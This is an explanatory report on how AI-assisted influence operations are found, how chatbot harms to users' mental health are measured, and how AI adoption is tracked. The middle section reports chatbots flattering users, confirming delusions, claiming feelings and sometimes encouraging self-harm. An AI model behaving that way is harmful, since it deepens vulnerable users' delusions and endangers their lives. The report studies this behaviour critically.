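In January 2023, before most of these cases, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would make influence operations cheaper, larger, more persuasive and harder to discover. In *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) tested such expectations against nine operations documented by their company, the network analysis firm Graphika, and by others. They found that AI had increased the operations' speed and scale, but quality remained low and, judging by public engagement figures, the operations rarely reached real audiences.

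Some operations have made obvious mistakes. CopyCop, a Russian operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes left its instructions to the AI model in published articles. Falsos Amigos, a network of 11 websites that disguised articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN as independent news, left the broadcaster's logo on some of the pictures.

The finding about quality was probably fair for 2025 but is already dated. By August 2026 Meta was describing invented people whose faces stayed the same across photographs and videos, which would once have taken a lot of manual work. The finding about reach has a different weakness, because it relies on public engagement. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, collected 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy nevertheless judge that it failed to gain organic engagement, because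 some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. Bought or automated views would explain this, but so would real viewers who don't comment. Roughly half of British social media users no longer post, share or comment at all, so a lack of comments is weaker evidence than it used to be that nobody is watching.

Assessments of CopyCop's reach depend heavily on the measure used. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe engagement with its posts as minimal, but VIGINUM, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, concluded that the operation had already achieved very high visibility. Both can be right, since a claim may spread widely after someone else repeats it, even if the original post gets few likes.

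Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect much worse. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) warns of large groups of AI agents that each maintain a lasting identity, join real communities, adapt to the replies they get and pursue a common goal with little human direction. Such a swarm would undermine the detection method described above, because its accounts would not need to share the same links or post at the same time, and each would have its own style and history. Without copied posts to make them stand out as a cluster, the accounts might look like unrelated people.

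Parts of this already exist. Anthropic removed an account that was using Claude to build a commercial election platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts, and its operators had loaded it with census data and millions of voter records covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies. One setting let users choose how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million. However, the platform showed no sign of spreading into real communities. The Israeli network in the table connected its fake accounts to a commercial AI model that wrote comments to suit each post. Meta says it has not seen attackers make extensive, large-scale use of agents that plan and adapt by themselves.

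The disagreement is about what influence operations lack. If they lack text, AI has removed the obstacle, and one would expect more impressive results by now. Fish Food and the Burke Institute suggest that they lack an audience, which is why operators rent popular accounts, buy adverts or try to place articles in established newspapers. Those who fear swarms can accept this and reply that people build audiences through patient conversation, which agents will soon do at low cost. The 2026 cases don't rule that out, since they mostly show operators using AI to produce more posts, and few used it to befriend people.

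In one operation, someone cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran. Counting views or followers would not have detected it.

### Weak operations, or only the weak ones caught

The small numbers in these reports have at least four possible explanations. The operations may be weak. Companies may have stopped them before they could grow, as Anthropic says it did in several cases. Much of their reach may be in places where nobody can measure it. Or investigators may mainly catch clumsy operations.

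Published cases can give a severely distorted picture if investigators catch crude operations more often than careful ones. Suppose there are 100 operations, of which 80 are crude and 20 are careful, and investigators catch 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the careful ones. They will find 72 crude operations and two careful ones, so crude operations will make up 97% of the published cases but only 80% of all operations. A reader of the reports would reasonably but wrongly conclude that careful operations hardly exist.

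Meta says that detection based on behaviour still works against operations that use AI, citing the networks it found this year through behavioural and technical signals. Those detections are good evidence that AI does not automatically hide an operation. But the report does not include the networks Meta missed, so it can't be used to work out what share of operations the method finds.

Selection can also work the other way. An operation that reaches millions attracts journalists, rival politicians and angry users, any of whom may expose it. If large operations are easier to find, the published cases would overstate typical reach. Some of the operations caught did have large audiences. The Pages run from France and Spain had more than 180,000 followers, whom the operators attracted with patriotic adverts before slipping in political posts. An Iranian network of just 35 accounts had about 79,400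 followers on Instagram, where it posed as American students and activists.

The most useful cases are those discovered for reasons unrelated to their success. OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign from a careless user, and would have learned of it the same way if the campaign had succeeded. Its visible reach was tiny. Leaked papers from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, described AI systems that profile individuals and tailor messages to them, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign that worked this way. Both cases are some evidence that these operations are weak. But there are only two cases, and in each the search for results covered only public material.

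An influence operation that reaches few people can also do serious harm, because an operation against one person succeeds if it silences them. The Chinese status reports described campaigns against individual dissidents. In one, operators posted a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, who was alive, and OpenAI found that false reports of his death had spread in August 2023. In another, operators claimed to have provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account.

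Even the common measure of an operation's success has this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one, for content that stays in one community on one platform, to category six. No Bell, a Russian operation that praised Russia to African readers, reached category four because African news sites published its articles, many of them under the name of a Norwegian-trained scholar who apparently does not exist. Its most followed Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers. Fish Food had a post with more than 150,000 views but reached only category three, because no mainstream outlet picked up its content. The scale tracks how far content travels between communities, and is a poor measure of how many people read or believed it. An operation that moved through 1,000 private groups could easily look like category one to anyone who found it.

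According to DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it is still uncertain whether they change public opinion. The cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that easily produced AI text does not find an audience by itself, but they are not enough to conclude that covert operations using AI have little reach, especially on messaging apps, where almost all of the evidence is missing.

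### Fewer people looking

Many of these discoveries began with a tip from outside the company. Anthropic found the user in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian mercenaries and their influence. A lead from Meta led OpenAI to No Bell, and information from OpenAI led Meta to the Burke Institute. Companies can search their own records in ways outsiders can't, but they often rely on outsiders to learn what to search for.

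Several of the teams that used to supply such leads have closed or shrunk. Stanford University cut back the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2024, after lawsuits and congressional inquiries into its work on elections. In February 2025 US Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had warned platforms about foreign operations. Two months later the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the closure by accusing the office of helping to censor Americans. People who share that objection see these decisions as reducing surveillance of political speech, and they may be right about particular cases, but the closures also removed staff whose job was to find foreign networks.

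The companies publish less often too. Meta published a threat report for every quarter of 2024, combined the second and third quarters of 2025 into one report, and now publishes twice a year. Independent groups still find networks. In June 2026 DFRLab reported that a domestic network was using Philippine Facebook pages to discredit activists while a Chinese network used the same pages to attack the government.

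When fewer people investigate interference, reports of it can fall even as interference grows. AI providers' records are the best remaining source on how operators work, but providers can fill the gap in reporting only for operators who use their models.

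## Measuring harm to people who use AI systems

Adoption harm is harm that arises from ordinary use of AI systems, such as dependence, worsened mental illness or the results of following bad advice. It often leaves no public trace, whereas influence operations usually leave some. It usually develops in a private conversation, and the user may tell nobody or may not see it as harm.

In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of American adolescents and young adults, 19.2% of respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. The share who had asked was 27.7% among people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor, so doctors who don't ask about chatbots will often miss this use. Patients who mention a chatbot may not describe what they told it, according to the review *The Parallel Consultation*.

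Families can also miss the harm. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. After confiscating her phone, they found thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. Its replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers.

### What AI companies count

An AI provider can search conversations that nobody else can read. The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, states in which people can lose touch with reality. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't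 be added together.

To produce such a figure, a company first writes a guide to what counts as a sign. OpenAI had outside clinicians review its definitions. Software then flags conversations that fit the guide, and the company divides the number of users with flagged conversations by the number of users active that week. The result is the share of users who wrote something that looked like a symptom, not the share who were diagnosed.

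When software looks for something rare, small errors can greatly change the estimate. Suppose it flags 700 of every million users, or 0.07%, and catches 70% of those who show signs. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, about 100 of the 700 flags are false, and the true number of users showing signs is 600 ÷ 0.7, or about 857. If it wrongly flags six in 10,000, about 600 flags are false and the true number is about 143. The true numbers differ sixfold, even though the software correctly clears more than 99.9% of unaffected users in both cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases, and it warned that its estimates might change materially. Its announcement gave no error rates.

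Assuming 800 million weekly users, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the small percentages into 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new percentages. At the old rates, 900 million users would mean 630,000 and 1.35 million people. Many more people would show signs over a year than in any one week, about 14 times as many if each person's signs lasted four weeks and never returned.

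Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, with a tool that spares staff from reading them. It found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude confirmed a delusional belief. In 0.048%, there were signs that the distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief. The researchers consider the second figure a probable minimum, since people who act on bad advice may never return to tell the chatbot. At the first rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion.

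Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the classifier and compared its ratings with human ones. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human rating. This test is too lenient to confirm the 0.076% figure, because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe) and a moderate conversation rated severe would still count as agreement. Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single conversations, so they could not follow a belief that grew over several weeks.

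The team also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. If people enjoy the conversations that mislead them, a company will learn little about this harm from ratings and complaints.

Critics object that outsiders can't check the classifiers behind such figures. The objection applies most strongly to OpenAI's October 2025 estimates. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by OpenAI and MIT, gives the instructions for the classifiers used on more than three million conversations. Even with these instructions, outsiders can't tell how often a classifier is wrong without conversations to test it on.

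AI tools that label chat messages can have high error rates. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used an AI model to label messages that chatbot users had given them. Two of the researchers then read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 for violent ones. The team recommends treating percentages from such tools with caution.

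The companies reply that releasing conversations would harm users. People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, affairs and illnesses, and a relative or employer might recognise the story even without a name. Users who feared publication might stop asking for help. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers without anyone reading the conversations, to protect users' privacy.

This is a good argument against publishing transcripts, but a much weaker one against publishing error rates or letting an independent auditor test a classifier inside the company. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which outside researchers write questions about a sample of conversations, Claude answers them, and the researchers receive counts and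 summaries.

### Surveys and trials

Surveys can cover users of every chatbot, whereas a company's logs cover only its own users. But surveys miss harm that people don't recognise. In the survey of young Americans, 91.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called the advice somewhat or very helpful. Some of them may have believed bad advice. Surveys are especially poor at finding delusions that a chatbot has strengthened, because people don't recognise their own delusions as false.

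*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) tests whether a person's risk of psychosis is linked to how they use AI. Such a link could arise because chatbots raise the risk or because people already at risk turn to them. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the chatbot use or the risk came first.

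Researchers can follow the same people over time, but many drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and approached them again about a year later. Only 439 answered. The study linked sustained use for companionship to lower wellbeing, after a statistical correction for the 743 people who dropped out. Any such correction depends on assumptions about why they did. Some may have lost interest and others may have become too unwell to answer, and these two groups would bias the result in opposite directions.

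Public posts still have some use for measuring harm. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared the social media activity of people who used AI companions with that of people who didn't, for a year before and after that use began, but the comparison covers only people who post.

Randomised trials assign people to treatments by chance, so researchers can separate the effect of a treatment from the kind of person who chooses it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of chatbot (text, a neutral voice and an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). Questionnaires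 measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. But the participants chose how long to chat, and someone who became lonelier for other reasons might have chatted more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness. The evidence on text and voice is firmer because the researchers assigned these at random. At equal levels of use, people using either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people using text, although the advantage faded with heavy use.

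Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using one is better or worse than not. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared participants who chatted with Replika, a companion app, with others who played online word games over the same 21 days. However, the researchers asked the Replika users not to disclose sensitive information, which protected them but discouraged some of the conversations most likely to do harm.

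Trials of this size can detect only common effects. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, a group of 981 would on average contain fewer than one. Having an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, at the usual statistical threshold, would take about 34,000 people in each of two groups. Participants in the trial also used AI much less than the people in the cases in the news. They averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user about 28, whereas some of the people Moore and colleagues studied exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

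### Cases that people report

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Some answered a survey the researchers advertised, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with ChatGPT.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbot claimed feelings or consciousness in all but one log. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The study included only logs with evidence of delusions, so it can't be used to estimate how often conversations go badly. It also has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so although chatbots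 flattered the 19 users constantly, they may flatter other users just as much.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. The true number is unknown because a case is counted only if someone recognises the problem, finds the organisation and wants to talk about it.

Incident databases depend mostly on journalists. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by a non-profit, groups press reports about the same event into one entry, and an OECD monitor uses software to sort news articles in a similar way. Researchers can use them to find early examples of a new kind of harm, but can't calculate a rate from them because there is no known total to divide by. The number of entries depends on how much harm occurs, how much of it reaches a reporter and how many of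 those stories editors publish. After a widely reported suicide, editors may want more such stories, so the count could rise while the harm stays the same. Deaths are also far more likely to make the news than cases of people slowly losing touch with friends.

Lawsuits can bring out records that no researcher could obtain, because each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. These may include internal safety tests and the full record of a user's conversations. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that it then reinforced their delusions (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms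 Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to protections such as parental controls and break reminders. It already faced suits from Florida, filed in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia, filed in September, as well as dozens of private suits.

A legal complaint is one side's account, written to win the case. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances, and said the cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling in court. That is reasonable, but the most informative documents may stay sealed as a result, or a settlement may end a case before a trial makes them public. Even a verdict would reveal little about how often such harm occurs, because consumer protection cases like those of the eight states depend largely on whether a company misled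 the public, and private suits usually concern one person's experience.

### How often chatbots worsen delusions

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for delusions and related symptoms that appear or worsen during long use of a chatbot, but it isn't a recognised diagnosis.

Hospital records show how many such cases doctors have noticed. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026 for terms such as "ChatGPT". Excluding irrelevant records and patients without psychosis left 73 people. Three raters read the notes and judged that 28 of them had experienced AI psychosis. Another 17 had used chatbots without apparent harm, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded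 chatbot use.

How common this seems depends on which group of patients the 28 are compared with. They make up 0.013% of the hospital's 215,712 mental health patients, a total given in Lee's *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* ("What is 'AI psychosis'?", 2026). But they make up 62% of the 45 patients with psychosis whose notes recorded chatbot use. The 0.013% is probably too low, because it counts every patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots as unharmed. The 62% is probably too high, because doctors are more likely to write about a chatbot that seems to have caused trouble.

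A Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. Moore and colleagues report that the team found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed their mental health. One of the Danish researchers, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, told Neuroscience News that these cases were only the tip of the iceberg.

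The table compares what each source can contribute on delusions.

| Source | Cases or rate | Out of | Evidence about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.07% with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users active in a week | None; the signs may predate use |
| Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% with severe potential to distort beliefs | 1.5 million Claude conversations | The chatbot's replies, without the user's medical history |
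| Vanderbilt records | 28 patients | 215,712 mental health patients | Raters' judgments from doctors' notes |
| Danish records | 38 patients, with harms of any kind | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | Doctors' notes |
| Moore and colleagues | 19 people | No known total | The order of messages, with no comparison group |
| Human Line Project | Almost 300 cases | No known total | Accounts from people who came forward |
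| Fang and colleagues | Not measured | 981 trial participants | Random assignment, but too few people for rare harms |
| Lawsuits | Individual cases | No known total | Potentially full logs and company documents, in disputed cases |

Three of these figures are about 0.07%, including the Danish one (38 ÷ 54,000), but they don't confirm one another. OpenAI counted users in a week, Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and the Danish team counted patients over almost three years.

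The Vanderbilt rate for psychiatric patients is lower than OpenAI's rate for ordinary users because the Vanderbilt team tried to count harm caused by use, and could find only cases that a doctor had recorded. OpenAI estimated prevalence, which is how many users show signs for any reason, including people who were ill before they first used ChatGPT.

Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis, and that 650 of them would have shown the same signs without a chatbot. The chatbot then accounts for 50 cases. If the rate later rises to 900 per million because more people who are already ill sign up, the chatbot still accounts for only 50. The chatbot may also have made some of the 650 much worse, which a count of people with signs would not show. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and none of the sources in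 the table does this for delusions.

Chatbots seem to worsen existing problems more often than they cause new ones. The Vanderbilt raters called the chatbot an "amplifier" of existing distorted ideas in 18 of the 28 cases. By Lee's account, in only three cases did they call it a "catalyst", meaning that it set off symptoms in someone who had none. A researcher who helped define these categories explained in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that a true catalyst is very hard to prove. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, so they had no earlier episode to compare with.

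Most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering users. The timing is consistent with the idea that flattery contributes to delusions. But chatbot use was also growing quickly, and doctors may have begun to ask about it more often after reading about such cases.

Individual case reports give the most detail, but each case has other possible causes. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. However, she was taking antidepressants and stimulants, and her family had a history of mental illness, according to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose psychosis followed drug use. It treats the chatbot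 as one of several factors in his illness, although the chatbot's replies supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The 13-year-old girl in London had a fever and had gone without sleep, either of which might have contributed to her confusion.

Experiments and models make it more plausible that chatbots can reinforce false beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a rule with the help of an AI agent. A popular chatbot's default behaviour made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fitted statistical models to chat logs like those that Moore and colleagues collected. A model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. This result would be expected if chatbots reinforce delusions,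 but a worsening illness could produce part of the same pattern by changing what a person writes from one message to the next.

Chatbots probably sometimes strengthen delusions that are already forming, but how often is unknown. It is much less certain whether they cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford University plan to compare patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Where the records are good enough, the comparison could show whether a patient's symptoms began before or after the long conversations.

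## Tracking who gains access to AI capabilities

Judging whether the number of users harmed by AI is large requires knowing how many people use AI and what they do with it. Governments also want this information to track capability diffusion, the spread of AI capabilities to more people, organisations and states. A trade ministry might ask whether small firms can now analyse their own sales data, and a biosecurity official might ask whether untrained people can now do laboratory work that used to take years of practice.

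Public discussion often conflates how many people use AI, what they use it for, and what they can now do that they could not do before. These can change independently. If a million people who already write good letters start drafting them with ChatGPT, the number of users rises by a million and many of them save time, but nobody gains an ability. The number of users barely changes when twenty people use a model to write malicious software that they could not have written before, and no survey would detect their new ability.

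### How many people and firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses about AI. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but about 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey were using generative AI for their jobs.

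Part of the gap comes from counting every firm equally, whether it has three employees or 30,000, and most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms that used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026 employed 32% of workers.

Even if everyone at the firms that reported using AI used it themselves, another 9% of workers would have to be at firms that reported no use, or in jobs the business survey doesn't cover, such as government. Some employees probably use a personal chatbot account without telling the manager who fills in the form. The population survey could also overestimate use, because it runs online and may attract people who are keener on new technology.

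The wording of the survey question also affects measured AI use. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its adverts could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December. Allen therefore measures growth only up to September 2025, when the share of firms using AI was 68% higher than a year earlier.

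Firms have become better at predicting their own AI use. In the third quarter of 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, and it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were. The totals would be this close even if many firms were wrong, as long as their errors cancelled out.

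A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how much a firm uses AI. A law firm where one partner tried a chatbot gives the same answer as a bank that runs its customer service on one. Surveys of individuals, such as Ofcom's, have the same limitation.

Each AI provider can directly count activity on its own service. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that more than a billion people used ChatGPT and that the gap between countries was narrowing, with parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania catching up. The March report of Anthropic's Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) found that the gap had widened slightly for Claude. The 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of per-capita use in February, up from 45%.

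Both findings can be true, because Claude and ChatGPT have different users and the companies use different measures. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports the fastest growth in Africa and Asia, relative to each region's number of users in July 2023. Use can grow faster in a country that started with few users even as the gap between it and other countries widens. If use rises from 1 person in 100 to 8 in one country, and from 10 to 40 in another, the first has grown eightfold and the second fourfold, but the gap has widened from 9 people in 100 to 32.

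Similarly, rankings show whether a country has overtaken others, but not how far it remains behind the leaders. Haiti, for example, rose from 91st to 82nd in messages per person in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). OpenAI also leaves out countries where it does not operate, including China, so its figures miss a very large population that uses other companies' models.

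### What people use AI for

The largest published studies of what people use AI for come from AI providers. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarises a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, who used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations. They found that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to do a task such as drafting or programming, and 11% expressed something without asking for either. About 30% of use was for work.

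OpenAI now updates such figures regularly in a series called Signals. Academics have checked some of the findings without the company's help. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) analyses conversations that users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated to researchers. The table compares these studies with Anthropic's.

| Study | Sample | Use outside work | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues, 2025 | 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations | About 70% | Business accounts |
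| OpenAI Signals, September 2026 | 1 million ChatGPT messages a month from adults | 67.8% | Enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex, users who opted out |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 1 million Claude.ai conversations from one week | 42% personal and 12% coursework | Use through the developer interface, which Anthropic analyses separately |
| *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2026 | 202,590 conversations from 1,252 donors | Personal use is the majority in all four countries | Everyone who did not donate |

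Work, particularly programming, makes up more of Claude's use than ChatGPT's. Coding and related tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, while OpenAI called coding a niche activity on ChatGPT. Describing AI users in general from one company's data would therefore badly misrepresent the other's users.

Another difference is that Signals counts messages, while Anthropic counts conversations. If someone has one work conversation of 30 messages and two personal conversations of five messages each, work makes up a third of their conversations but three-quarters of their messages.

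The studies also define their categories differently. The four-country study found that expressive conversations had grown to a fifth or more of use, about double OpenAI's 11%. But it counted a conversation as expressive if the user attached a personal disclosure to a concrete request. A request for help with a letter to a landlord that mentions a painful divorce would be "expressing" in that study and "doing" in OpenAI's. The four-country study also drew its topics from the conversations instead of using a fixed list, and found local uses, such as religion and earning money online, that a standard list would group under general categories.

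People may be doing more work with ChatGPT even though work makes up a smaller share of their messages. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, found in the Signals files that this share fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026. If the total number of messages only doubled, the number of work messages would still have risen by about a quarter. Some work has also moved to places the series excludes. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use because they leave out enterprise accounts and Codex.

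OpenAI also revised the series when it raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million. The older study put non-work use above 70% in June 2025, while the new series puts it at 67.8% in September 2026. The revision could account for the entire difference, so the two figures don't show that work use recovered slightly.

Errors by the classifying software distort these estimates less than they distort estimates of rare harms. If the software mislabels 5% of work messages and 5% of other messages, a true work share of 32% comes out at about 34%. OpenAI also adds noise to every figure to protect individual users, which matters more for small groups, and it suppresses figures based on 100 or fewer weighted messages.

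The date of a sample can affect its results more than its size does. Until 2026, each Economic Index report covered a single week. The latest, Anthropic (2026), published in June, samples conversations continuously and shows personal use rising from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Between the two previous reports, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday during the second sample.

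Anthropic also linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' use of Claude. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic excluded people who rarely used Claude and says the group is not representative. The survey is still useful for comparing what people say with what they do. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their job than Anthropic's records showed it doing, perhaps because the survey reached unusually heavy users.

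Companies choose which of these questions to study. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often answer their own questions. Outsiders can study what they like in public collections of conversations, but these are skewed towards casual use.

### Finding AI in published text

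Researchers can also estimate the use of AI from what people and organisations publish, without company records. The method works because AI models use some words more often than people do. Suppose a word appears in 1% of texts written by people, in 5% of texts written by AI, and in 1.8% of a new sample. If a share α of the sample is AI text, the word should appear in (1 − α) × 1% + α × 5% of the texts. Setting this equal to 1.8% gives 1 + 4α = 1.8, so α is 0.2, or 20%.

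An estimate based on one word is unreliable. In a sample of 1,000 texts, chance could easily turn 18 appearances of the word into 12 or 24, which would change the estimated share of texts written with AI to 5% or 35%. Researchers therefore use many words at once and choose the share, α, that makes the whole sample most probable. They take the human word frequencies from texts written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the AI frequencies from texts they have a model write. This method estimates the share for the whole collection but does not identify which texts used AI.

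*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang et al., 2025) tested its method for estimating the share of AI text on job postings where that share was known. For operations jobs, the method estimated a true share of 10% as 10.9%, and 25% as 25.6%. For scientists' jobs, it estimated 0% as 2%, and 2.5% as 4.8%. At low shares, the errors were larger than the method's calculated margins of error, and the estimates were all too high, so a bigger sample would not remove the errors. Overestimating by two points matters little when the true share is 20%, but it can nearly double a true share of 2.5%.

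Liang and colleagues then applied the method to text from January 2022 to September 2024. The results also form a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). By late 2024, AI had written or modified roughly 18% of the text in complaints to a US financial regulator, up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases, and just under 10% in small firms' job postings. The samples included 687,241 complaints and 304.3 million job postings. These figures are shares of text, not of people or firms, so one company that posts thousands of adverts can outweigh hundreds that post one each.

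Growth in the detected use of AI to write texts such as press releases and complaints seemed to level off in 2024. Either most people who wanted AI to help them write were already using it, or newer models wrote in ways the method could not detect. Ofcom found that use of AI tools among UK adults was still rising that year, which makes undetected AI text plausible, but the new users may not write press releases or complaints.

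A change of model can make the formula's estimate wrong. Suppose AI still writes 20% of the sample, but a newer model uses the telltale word in only 2% of its texts. The word now appears in 1.2% of the sample. A researcher who still assumes 5% for AI text will estimate α at 5% and report that AI writing has fallen by three-quarters, when it hasn't changed. The formula can also overestimate AI writing. If people pick up the word from reading AI text and use it in 1.4% of what they write themselves, the formula gives 10% for a sample with no AI text in it.

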